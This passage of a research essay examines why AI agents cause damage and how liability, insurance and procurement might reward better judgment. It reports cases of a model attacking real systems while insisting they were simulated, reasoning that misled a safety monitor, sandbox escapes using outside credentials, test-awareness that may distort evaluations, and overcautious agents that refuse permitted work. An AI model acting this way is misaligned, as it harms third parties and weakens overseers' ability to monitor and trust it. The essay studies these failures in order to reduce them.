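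These results seem to show weak restraint, since the model could predict the harm correctly and attacked anyway. However, the question may have prompted the model to consider the harm, in which case it was able to predict the harm but didn't do so while working.

Anthropic ran a relevant experiment using a separate incident in which Mythos 5 had attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. The researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let the model continue. It became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behavior hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An agent that had merely overlooked the danger should have stopped on weaker evidence.

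The same investigation suggests that weak restraint can damage foresight. The researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 the results of its commands one at a time, without the task history. These copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic calls the model's behavior during the incident "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. Outside forecasts might not correct it, because the agent can explain them away too. Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of the monitors that Anthropic tested on the incident. That monitor accepted that the systems were simulated and raised no alarm.

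In the most serious of these cases, the problem was more that the agent failed to use its prediction of harm, or to be stopped by it, than that it couldn't predict the harm. This may not be true of all reckless agents, because investigators chose these incidents for being alarming, and several came from exercises in which the model had orders to attack something. An agent that deletes a database during routine maintenance may more often not know what the database holds.

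### What has reduced the behavior

Some successful remedies teach a model nothing about computer systems, which suggests that the model lacked more than foresight about those systems. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

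This supports the view that restraint can be taught, though not conclusively. Giving advice on a dilemma is also practice in thinking through consequences, so the training may have improved foresight as well as restraint. And a model that behaves well in a fictional dilemma may still run a destructive command during a long coding session.

Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a test not used in training. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

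Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, improved further on a related measure. Help Net Security reported that month that in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment with known gaps), the model used outside credentials or files in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Staying inside a boundary requires very little prediction, so a drop this large probably reflects more restraint.

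The improvement might also reflect better recognition of tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that a judge model linked internal signs that Mythos 5.2 suspected a test to a choice Mythos made in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gives little indication of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement would remain in real work.

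Information can also help. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) reports that simple measures applied at the time of use made Claude models reach outside a weakened sandbox up to 96% less often. One measure is to describe the sandbox and its rules to the model. To the extent that this description works by itself, some models cross boundaries because they don't know where the boundaries are.

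Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, warned that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. A developer who has taught an agent not to delete databases therefore can't assume it will hesitate before sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

### A test that would separate the causes

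Researchers could take situations in which an agent sometimes does damage and run each one many times under different conditions. They would ask a separate copy of the agent what the damaging action would cause, so that the question didn't alert the copy doing the task. They would then give some copies doing the task a verified forecast of the damage, and give others no new information but require them to reason before acting.

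| Main cause | Separate copy's forecast | Effect of a verified forecast | Effect of reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor foresight | Misses the damage | Agent stops | Little change |
| Unused foresight | Predicts the damage | Agent stops | Agent stops |
| Weak restraint | Predicts the damage | Agent carries on | Agent carries on |

To rule out general caution, as in tests of guardrails, the researchers should give another group an irrelevant message of the same length and include a harmless version of each situation. They should also vary authorization separately from damage, because Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorization.

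The researchers could also estimate the weight *w* that an agent gives to harm. Suppose a shortcut saves $100 of work and may cause $10,000 of damage. An agent that weighs harm fully should take the shortcut only when the risk is below 1%. The researchers would tell the agent the true risk and raise it from trial to trial. If the agent kept taking the shortcut until the risk reached 10%, its *w* would be about 0.1. To measure foresight separately, they could ask the agent to estimate risks it hasn't been told and compare its estimates with the true risks.

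The experiment would need far fewer trials if it started from difficult situations. If an agent did damage in 20% of trials and a forecast halved that rate, about 200 trials in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At Mythos Preview's rate of 0.3%, detecting a halving would take about 16,000 trials in each group.

The agent would also have to believe that the damage was real, since it could otherwise reasonably ignore the forecast. Researchers could replay records of real work, as Anthropic did, and use readings of the agent's internal state to exclude trials where it suspected a test. They could also run part of the experiment on a company's live systems and secretly make every deletion reversible. The agent would then be right that real people depended on the data, but no data would be lost.

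## Whether safer agents are given riskier work

An agent with better foresight and more restraint should cause fewer accidents on the same work. But people who watch an agent succeed may give it more work, trust it with more valuable systems and check it less. This would be *risk compensation*, which means taking on more risk because something has become safer. If the effect is strong enough, better judgment could leave total harm unchanged or even increase it.

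### From seat belts to software

The best-known study of risk compensation is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 analysis of US rules that required carmakers to install safety equipment such as seat belts. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20% higher without the equipment. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, in part because better-protected drivers took more risks. Some of the data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but increased pedestrian deaths and nonfatal accidents.

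A later review by James Hedlund (2000), cited in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), found that people compensate for safety measures in some contexts and not in others. Neither Peltzman's nearly complete offset nor zero offset is therefore a good default assumption. Hedlund identified four things that matter: whether people notice the safety measure, whether it affects them, whether they have a reason to change their behavior, and whether they are free to change it.

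All four factors seem to favor risk compensation with AI agents. Users notice when an agent stops making mistakes, and they spend less time repairing its work. They usually want more work done, and they can often give an agent more freedom by changing a setting.

### How much more risk cancels the gain

The expected harm *H* from an agent is the number of actions *N*, times the chance *p* that an action causes an accident, times the average damage *D* per accident:

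$$H = N \cdot p \cdot D$$

Suppose a company replaces its agent with one that has a quarter of the accident rate.

| Situation | Actions | Accident rate | Damage per accident | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 1,000 | 0.4% | 1 | 4 |
| Safer agent, same work | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 |
| Safer agent, three times the work | 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 3 |
| Safer agent, three times the work and twice the damage at stake | 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 6 |

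Harm falls only if

$$\frac{N_{\text{new}}}{N_{\text{old}}} \cdot \frac{D_{\text{new}}}{D_{\text{old}}} < \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{new}}}$$

In the last row, the left side is 3 × 2 = 6 and the right side is 4, so harm rises. The safer agent would have prevented 3 units of harm on the same work. Tripling the work adds back 2 units, an offset of 67%. If the damage at stake also doubles, 5 units are added back, an offset of 167%.

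The company also has to measure *p* on the new work. If the agent's accident rate is 0.1% on routine repairs but 0.2% on the harder jobs it now gets, the harm in the last row is 12.

### The mountaineering guide

In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview was its best-aligned model to date on essentially every dimension it could measure, but that the model probably also posed the greatest alignment risk. The company explained this by comparing the model to a mountaineering guide. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because clients hire the expert for harder climbs and can be taken to more remote and dangerous places.

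When a more capable model misunderstands a request, it can do more damage. It also tends to choose methods that ordinary users find hard to follow, so users who supervise casually catch less. And because it usually does well, users have a reason to give it more autonomy and more powerful tools, and to watch it less closely. Anthropic's staff did this with Mythos Preview and then saw a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions.

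In every test that isolated the model's own choices, all versions of Mythos Preview appeared less risky than Opus 4.6. Anthropic still rated the overall risk from misaligned models as higher than before, though very low. It therefore attributes the increase to the model's greater capability and the new uses this made possible. The rating is the company's judgment and does not measure the total damage.

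### Separating skill from trust

People would hire a highly skilled guide for harder climbs even if the guide were no more careful than others, so the danger of those climbs comes from the guide's skill. If the climbers stop checking their own ropes because the guide is known to be careful, that danger comes from their trust in the guide's care. A strategy of advancing AI judgment first is responsible only for the risks people take because the AI has better judgment.

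If the new agent in the earlier example is also more capable, its skill alone might lead the company to give it 2,000 actions with twice the damage at stake. At the old accident rate, expected harm would rise from 4 to 16, but better judgment cuts it to 4. The company then trusts the agent with another 1,000 actions, which raises expected harm to 6. Better judgment has therefore prevented 12 units of harm, and the actions added through trust have offset 2 of them, or 17%. Someone who compared only the harm before and after would see a rise from 4 to 6 and wrongly conclude that the safer agent had made things worse.

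Some evidence suggests that trust matters apart from skill. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it stopped or a user interrupted it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches (the top 0.1%) nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. If new skills had been the only cause, they should have jumped in length whenever Anthropic released a model, but they rose smoothly. Growing trust could explain this, as could more ambitious projects or product improvements.

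### What happens to supervision

New users of Claude Code let it work without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

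That interpretation is plausible, but not every interruption is a safety check. About a third of interruptions supplied missing context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Watching an agent also works only if the user has time to react, and the PocketOS agent took nine seconds. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start.

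Harder work gets less supervision. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This is partly because nobody wants to approve hundreds of steps one by one. The same problem arises when an agent produces more than people can read. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code to between 10,000 and 20,000 with coding agents, and another whose team could not review code as fast as agents wrote it.

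A controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly attention can fade. In it, 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Some mistakes visibly failed a test, while others passed the tests and could be found only by checking further. When a hidden mistake came immediately after a visible failure, participants fixed it 50% of the time. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only one of 11 cases. These groups were small, and participants did no better overall after a visible failure than before it, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

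The participants also tended to be confident when they missed a hidden mistake, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of those cases. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, one user described the effect of repeated success: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes shortcuts that even experienced developers take, such as assuming that an agent will follow its stated plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Better displays may not help much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and became more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

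Human supervision of agents can already be weak. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

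This decline increases accidents by only 14%, because when the share of dangerous commands that people catch falls from 17% to 5%, the share they let through rises from 83% to 95%. If good reviewers went from catching 90% to catching 50%, accidents would increase fivefold. Inattention can therefore undo much of a safety improvement only where people were supervising well to begin with.

Auto mode replaces most requests for permission with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Business customers who used auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes.

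As a rough estimate, if these figures applied to all work and the average damage stayed the same, the lower rate would reduce harm by 62%. The extra work would offset about 15% of that reduction, leaving a 52% reduction. Harm would rise only if the average damage more than doubled. But flagged sessions aren't typical, and customers who chose auto mode may already have been more productive. They may also leave the agent alone for longer or give it more important jobs, which a count of code changes wouldn't measure.

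### Whether agents themselves become bolder

An agent may also take more risk, without being reckless, when it learns that a safeguard protects it. In the first section's example, the quick fix was worth 10 with expected damage of 20, and the careful fix was worth 8 with expected damage of 0.4, so an agent that weighed harm fully chose the careful one.

Suppose the agent learns that a backup system will prevent 90% of the damage. The quick fix now scores 10 − 2 = 8, and the careful fix scores 8 − 0.04 = 7.96. The agent switches to the quick fix, and expected damage rises from 0.4 without the backup system to 2 with it. The switch is reasonable if the backup system does prevent 90% of the damage. If it prevents only half, the quick fix causes expected damage of 10, and the agent has made a bad choice because it trusted the safeguard too much.

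Models that choose by expected value should respond this way, and newer models increasingly choose by expected value. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a certain number of tokens and a 50% chance of 20. GPT-4.1 valued the gamble at about 7.57 tokens, which is cautious. GPT-5.6 valued it at 9.49, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. GPT-5.6 Sol paid surprisingly little attention to legal and moral constraints in the scenarios. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose, so the trend isn't inevitable. The researchers warn that such bets may not predict what an agent does at work.

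Malberg and colleagues directly tested 20 models for risk compensation, using invented management decisions. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, GPT-4o scored 0.29, so it showed some of the human tendency. But GPT-4o is now very old, and answering a question about a manager's decision is different from running a command. Zhao and colleagues described cases in which agents treated a forecast of no risk as permission. These cases are closer to real work but are only illustrations.

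### Better forecasts and bolder projects

Better foresight can also lead people to attempt things they would otherwise have avoided. Ozzie Gooen expects better forecasting to lead to more experimentation and innovation. Radical projects usually fail, so knowing early which ones are likely to succeed is very valuable. People with good forecasts could avoid more of the bad projects and try more of the promising ones.

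Suppose there are 100 possible projects, each costing 1, and 10 of them would return 5. Investors who can't tell which projects are good won't start any, since the average return is only 0.5. A forecaster then identifies 8 of the 10 good projects and mistakenly recommends 9 of the bad ones. Investors start all 17 and get back 40. If each project has a 1% chance of causing an accident, the expected number of accidents rises from zero to 0.17, even though every investor is making better decisions.

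### Measuring the offset

Researchers could measure the effect of trust by randomly assigning companies to three groups whose agents have the same skills. One group would keep the current version, another would get a safer version unannounced, and the third would get the safer version with accurate evidence of its safety. The difference in harm between the first two groups would show how much the improvement prevents before people react to it. The difference between the last two would show how much of that gain people give up when they know about it. The trial would have to be fairly short, because users of the unannounced version would eventually notice that it made fewer mistakes. A fourth group could get a more skilled but no safer version, to measure the effect of skill.

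The researchers would need to record how many actions the agent takes, the permissions users grant it, the value of the systems it can reach, and the time people spend checking its work. Accidents are rare, but every company makes decisions about permissions and supervision, so researchers could detect whether people give safer agents riskier work much sooner from these measures than from accident counts.

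They should also record what agents attempt. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that a guardrail can suppress visible harm while an agent keeps trying to break the rules. Suppose one agent attempts 40 destructive actions and a guardrail stops 38, while another attempts 4 and a weaker guardrail stops 2. Both cause two accidents, but if their owners come to trust them and switch off the guardrails, the first will cause ten times as many accidents as the second.

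Researchers could run a similar experiment on the agents themselves. They could give copies of an agent the same jobs on systems with a working backup, tell only half the copies about the backup, and compare how often each half takes a risky shortcut. In a simulated system, they could also tell some copies about a backup that doesn't exist, to see how much damage misplaced trust can do.

### When more risk is worth taking

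Taking more risk can be a sensible response to better safety. A driver with better brakes can arrive sooner without being in more danger. Suppose each action in the earlier table also brings a benefit of 0.01. The old agent produces benefits of 10 and harm of 4, for a net gain of 6. The safer agent, with three times the work and twice the damage at stake, produces benefits of 30 and harm of 6, for a net gain of 24. A company that receives all the benefits and bears all the harm is right to expand the work, even though the offset is 167%.

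The argument fails when other people bear the harm. If all the accidents hit outsiders, their losses rise from 4 to 6 and they get nothing in return, much like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study. The company has even more reason to expand, because its gain rises from 10 to 30. The combined gains still exceed the losses, but the outsiders didn't agree to bear those losses.

It also fails when an accident would end the benefits permanently. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 each year and has a 1% chance each year of causing such an accident. It will last 100 years on average, for a total benefit of about 100. If bolder use raises the yearly benefit to 1.5 and the risk to 2%, it will last only 50 years on average, for a total of about 75. Each year before the accident looks better than it would have with more cautious use, so experience encourages people to continue.

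When an agent becomes safer, its owner could let it do far more reversible work while keeping the number and stakes of its irreversible actions fixed. Permanent damage would then fall in line with the accident rate on those actions. In a sample of nearly a million agent actions, Anthropic judged that only 0.8% were irreversible. It similarly urged its first Mythos Preview users not to deploy the model where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse.

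## Who would pay for AI with better judgment

An owner who keeps a safer agent away from irreversible work gives up income, and a developer who trains agents to recognize such work spends money on something customers may never notice. Companies readily accept these costs when they would otherwise suffer the damage themselves. Any business that runs an agent on a live database has a reason to pay for one that won't delete the data. Traders have a clearer reason to pay for foresight, because a forecast slightly better than the market's can earn money within days. The AIA Forecaster, for example, came from an investment firm.

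Demand is much weaker for judgment that protects strangers or prevents accidents too rare for any one company to expect. It is also weak for advice the buyer would rather not hear. In Forethought's 2024 essay on AI and epistemics, Finnveden argues that political and self-serving motives already keep people from reasoning as well as current technology allows, and that these motives won't automatically disappear. He also notes that organizations have been slow to adopt human forecasting, even though it is useful. He guesses that this is because the methods don't help outsiders enough to beat experienced professionals, and because professions change slowly. He expects AI forecasting to spread more easily, partly because people are already used to measuring AI with numbers.

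### A safeguard that its buyer won't buy

Suppose a medical billing company uses an agent that has a 2% chance each year of publishing patients' records. If it did, the company would lose $500,000 and the patients would lose $4.5 million. A harm predictor that costs $20,000 a year would halve the chance.

| | Company | Patients | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss if the records get out | $500,000 | $4,500,000 | $5,000,000 |
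| Expected yearly saving from the predictor | $5,000 | $45,000 | $50,000 |
| Yearly cost of the predictor | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Net gain | −$15,000 | $45,000 | $30,000 |

Counting the benefits to everyone, the predictor is well worth its price, but the company would lose $15,000 a year by buying it. If there are 30,000 patients, each would gain by paying 67 cents a year toward it, but collecting each payment would cost more than 67 cents.

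In general, a company that thinks only of its own costs buys a safeguard if

$$s \cdot r \cdot L \geq c$$

where *L* is the total loss from an accident, *r* is how much the safeguard lowers the chance of one, *c* is the safeguard's cost, and *s* is the share of the loss that the company bears. Here *s* is 10% and would have to be at least 40%. Liability can raise *s*, and cheaper tools can lower *c*. Otherwise a charity or a government has to make up the difference.

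### What a donor should pay for

A donor with limited money would waste it on tools that would be built anyway. Finnveden therefore gives two tests for a worthwhile project: more computing power would not solve the problem by default, and industry does not already have strong reasons to solve it.

The first test comes from what AI researchers call the "bitter lesson", that general methods using more computing power tend to overtake systems built around human expertise. A forecasting system that follows a fixed series of steps written by experts may be excellent for a year, then lose to a larger model without them. Specialized forecasters have led general models by six months to a year, which fits this pattern. Finnveden prefers projects that become more useful as computing power grows, such as ways to produce large amounts of training data. The second test rules out work on making agents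 better at long tasks, which companies already spend heavily on.

Forecasting benchmarks and automatic question generation were among Finnveden's favorite projects in 2024. The table applies his tests to these and two other kinds of project as of late 2026.

| Project | Will more computing power solve it by default? | Does industry have strong reasons to solve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting benchmarks | No, someone still has to choose good questions | Increasingly, for ordinary events |
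| Question generation | Partly, since stronger models write better questions | Yes, because the questions are useful for training |
| Harm predictors | Partly, for common accidents | Yes for customers' own losses, much less for strangers' |
| Policy advice | Probably not, since outcomes rarely show whose advice was right | Little, if the advice is unwelcome |

xAI and Google DeepMind already compete on ForecastBench, so another benchmark of ordinary world events would add little. Donors could do more with tests of extreme outcomes or of an agent's own side effects, where stronger models don't reliably do better. For harm predictors, the neglected work is on accidents that hit outsiders, and a donor could pay to collect examples of them. Policy advice does best on both tests, but it is also the hardest of the four to evaluate. Finnveden would like governments to have such help eventually.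 He suspects that working with them involves more friction, so he would improve the tools elsewhere first, though he holds this view weakly.

Another of his ideas is valuable but needs an AI company's cooperation. If developers trained a model on text in chronological order, they could save copies trained only on text up to 1990, 2000 or 2010, and test which styles of reasoning predict events decades ahead. A developer has to commit to this before starting an expensive training run, and won't risk it without evidence that the ordering does no harm. Outsiders could run small trials to provide that evidence.

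Benchmarks and demonstrations can also be worth funding after they stop being technically useful, because they may persuade AI companies and governments to invest. Finnveden is unsure how well this works, since officials may rely more on their general impression of how clever a model is.

### When building the tools becomes cheap

Forethought's essay *AI for AI for Epistemics* argues that AI will soon make such tools much cheaper to build. Two years earlier, the main obstacle was that models were too weak. The essay argues that many useful tools would work with current models, and that the larger obstacle is now a lack of development effort. As AI takes over more of the design, engineering and experiments, anyone willing to supply enough computing power will be able to build strong tools quickly.

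If automation cut the price of the harm predictor from $20,000 to $4,000, the billing company would buy it without help. But the price includes running the predictor as well as building it. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, enforced predictions multiplied an agent's token use by three to six. Automated research lowers the running cost only if it also finds more efficient methods.

Even when these tools are cheap to build, people have to trust the right ones, and the tools have to stay accurate on questions where errors are hard to detect. Forecasting is the easy case, because a good forecaster can build up a public record. The essay suggests that investors are probably already interested. Philosophy is much harder, because people often can't tell whether an explanation has clarified something or merely feels satisfying. A model trained on their approval could therefore become persuasive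 instead of accurate.

Developers can use human judgment as a check, but it will make up a growing share of the cost. Suppose a tool costs $2 million to build, of which $100,000 pays experts to judge its answers. If automation cuts the other costs from $1.9 million to $100,000, the experts' share rises from 5% to half. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to leave the experts out. Donors could reduce the temptation by paying now for records that take human time to make, such as a large collection of people's judgments about which decisions were wise.

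Cheap development also doesn't guarantee that anyone with the computing power will use it this way. AI companies, governments and major charities may have other priorities, and the organizations with the best incentives often have the least money. As a compromise, the essay proposes that smaller organizations publicly evaluate the tools, which costs less than building them and gives large developers a reason to improve them.

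### The money so far

AI Impacts awarded $25,000 in its 2024 essay competition. Laine received $7,000, Thane Ruthenis $6,000, Leong $4,000 and Gabriel Recchia $3,000, and ten runners-up received $500 each. With 90 entries, the prizes came to about $280 per essay. Finnveden mentioned that year that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, had paid the company FutureSearch to develop forecasting tests, and that Metaculus was running a series of tournaments for bots.

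ARIA's £18 million for mathematical proof tools is the largest government sum among the projects described so far. Private investors have put money into preventing agents' mistakes. Harbor, a San Francisco startup, raised $10 million in October 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It wants to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions in advance and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

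Fortune reported in November 2026 that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year. That figure isn't comparable with these few grants and investments, which aren't a total for the field. Amazon's money pays for buildings and equipment with many uses, which could include running forecasters and harm predictors, and an AI company's ordinary training budget may pay for a good deal of judgment that nobody counts separately. Still, Harbor raised 400 times as much as AI Impacts gave away, and Harbor's customers would be buying protection for themselves.

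### What liability would reward

If the patients in the billing example could recover a third of their losses in court, the company would bear 40% of the total and would break even on the predictor. But making companies pay for accidents can also lead them to buy agents that refuse too much.

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 jobs a year, each worth $100 if the agent finishes it. Twenty of the jobs would each cause $10,000 of harm to outsiders. A reckless agent does every job. A cautious one refuses anything that looks risky, which is half the jobs. A discerning one refuses 25 jobs, including 19 of the 20 harmful ones.

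| Agent | Accidents | Profit without liability | Profit if the company pays for the harm | Profit with a $100,000 fine per accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | 20 | $100,000 | −$100,000 | −$1,900,000 |
| Cautious | 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Discerning | 1 | $97,500 | $87,500 | −$2,500 |

Without liability, the company does best with the reckless agent. If it pays for the harm, it prefers the discerning agent, or the cautious one if no discerning agent exists yet. In that case, better judgment would be worth $37,500 a year to the company, which gives developers an incentive to improve it. A fine of ten times the harm makes the cautious agent the best choice even when a discerning one is available. Large penalties can still make sense if most accidents go undetected. If courts catch only one accident in ten, a company that pays ten times the harm each time it is caught will,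 on average, pay for the harm it causes.

American law hasn't settled who must pay for damage caused by an AI agent. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration favors existing liability law over new safety rules, but that courts have few precedents on who must pay or how careful a developer has to be. Developers and users both influence what an agent does, as the PocketOS accident showed. If only developers paid, users would have less reason to limit an agent's access, and if only users paid, developers would have less reason to train better agents.

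Senator Josh Hawley wants to make developers liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill with civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents. Criminal law is poorly suited to reckless agents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told Hawley's hearing that prosecutors may have to prove intent under laws written for human offenders. Ohm recommended strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm even if they had been careful.

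Under a standard based on care, a developer may avoid paying by showing that it took the usual precautions. This gives it a reason to spend money on precautions that look good in court, whether or not they improve the agent's judgment. The Institute for Law & AI argues that strict liability would make developers ask how to make their systems safe instead of which boxes to check. The institute also responds to the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation, arguing that developers would pay only for the harm they cause.

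That reply is weaker when outsiders also receive most of the benefits. Suppose the company in the table keeps only a tenth of the value of each job and its customers get the rest. After paying for the harm, it loses $250 with the discerning agent and makes $5,000 with the cautious one. So it will choose the cautious agent, even though the discerning one is worth $37,500 more to everyone combined.

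The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing reckless agents directly. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) emphasizes the draft's civil penalties for violations and its emergency powers to stop dangerous models, neither of which depends on the amount of harm. A penalty for breaking a rule encourages whatever the rule requires, which might be good judgment, constant refusals or paperwork.

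Other proposals would make it easier for victims to collect. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would help third parties sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would void contracts that require others to reimburse a developer for what it owes. Without such a rule, a powerful developer could pass its liability on to customers and lose most of the incentive that liability creates. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the renewed calls for a replacement.

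No liability rule can make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $50 million runs an agent with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $5,000. Liability therefore does least to encourage foresight about the worst accidents.

### Whether insurers can recognize judgment

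Requiring companies to carry insurance could partly solve this problem, because a premium turns the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly bill. If one agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a $5 million claim and another has a 0.5% chance, the fair premiums are $100,000 and $25,000. A company would save $75,000 a year by choosing the agent with better judgment, even if neither ever had an accident.

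The insurer first has to tell the agents apart. In a given year, there is a 61% chance that none of 100 companies using the safer agent makes a claim, and still a 13% chance that none of 100 using the riskier one does. With so little evidence from claims, insurers will probably base discounts on things they can inspect, such as backups, restricted permissions and human approval. These precautions prevent damage, but a company could get the full discount with an agent that has terrible judgment and very little access.

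Many insurers are avoiding the risk instead of pricing it. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that AI exclusions are spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers haven't checked theirs. An exclusion makes the insured company pay for its own accidents, which may encourage care, but victims get nothing if the company goes bankrupt. According to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*, some British insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly while American ones concentrate on exclusions. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that cyber insurers have spent years defining what counts as a hack and now have to decide how agents fit in.

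A company like Harbor could learn much more than an ordinary insurer, because it would see the dangerous actions it blocked as well as the accidents. If it gave a discount to agents that rarely attempted such actions and still finished their work, it would be paying for judgment. But Harbor would have a reason to block too much, because it would pay for any accident it allowed, while its customers would bear most of the loss when it blocked a harmless action. The main limit would be the risk of losing customers.

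### Governments as buyers

A government that buys agents for its own offices can take harm to citizens into account even when no court would award damages. If 500 public offices faced the same choice as the billing company, predictors for all of them would cost $10 million a year and prevent $25 million of expected losses, most of them borne by the public.

If the government paid for the agent with the fewest accidents, an agent that refused half its work could win the contract. The government could instead test bidders' agents on a mix of harmless and harmful jobs, then score each agent by the value of its finished work minus the harm it caused. The discerning agent in the earlier table would score $87,500 and the cautious one $50,000. Officials would have to keep the test systems secret and replace them regularly, since developers would otherwise train agents to pass those particular tests.

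Governments can also require companies to buy oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. This creates a market for people who can evaluate an agent's judgment. But if auditors count only harmful actions, developers can satisfy them with agents that refuse more often. Audits should therefore also record how much harmless work each agent refuses.
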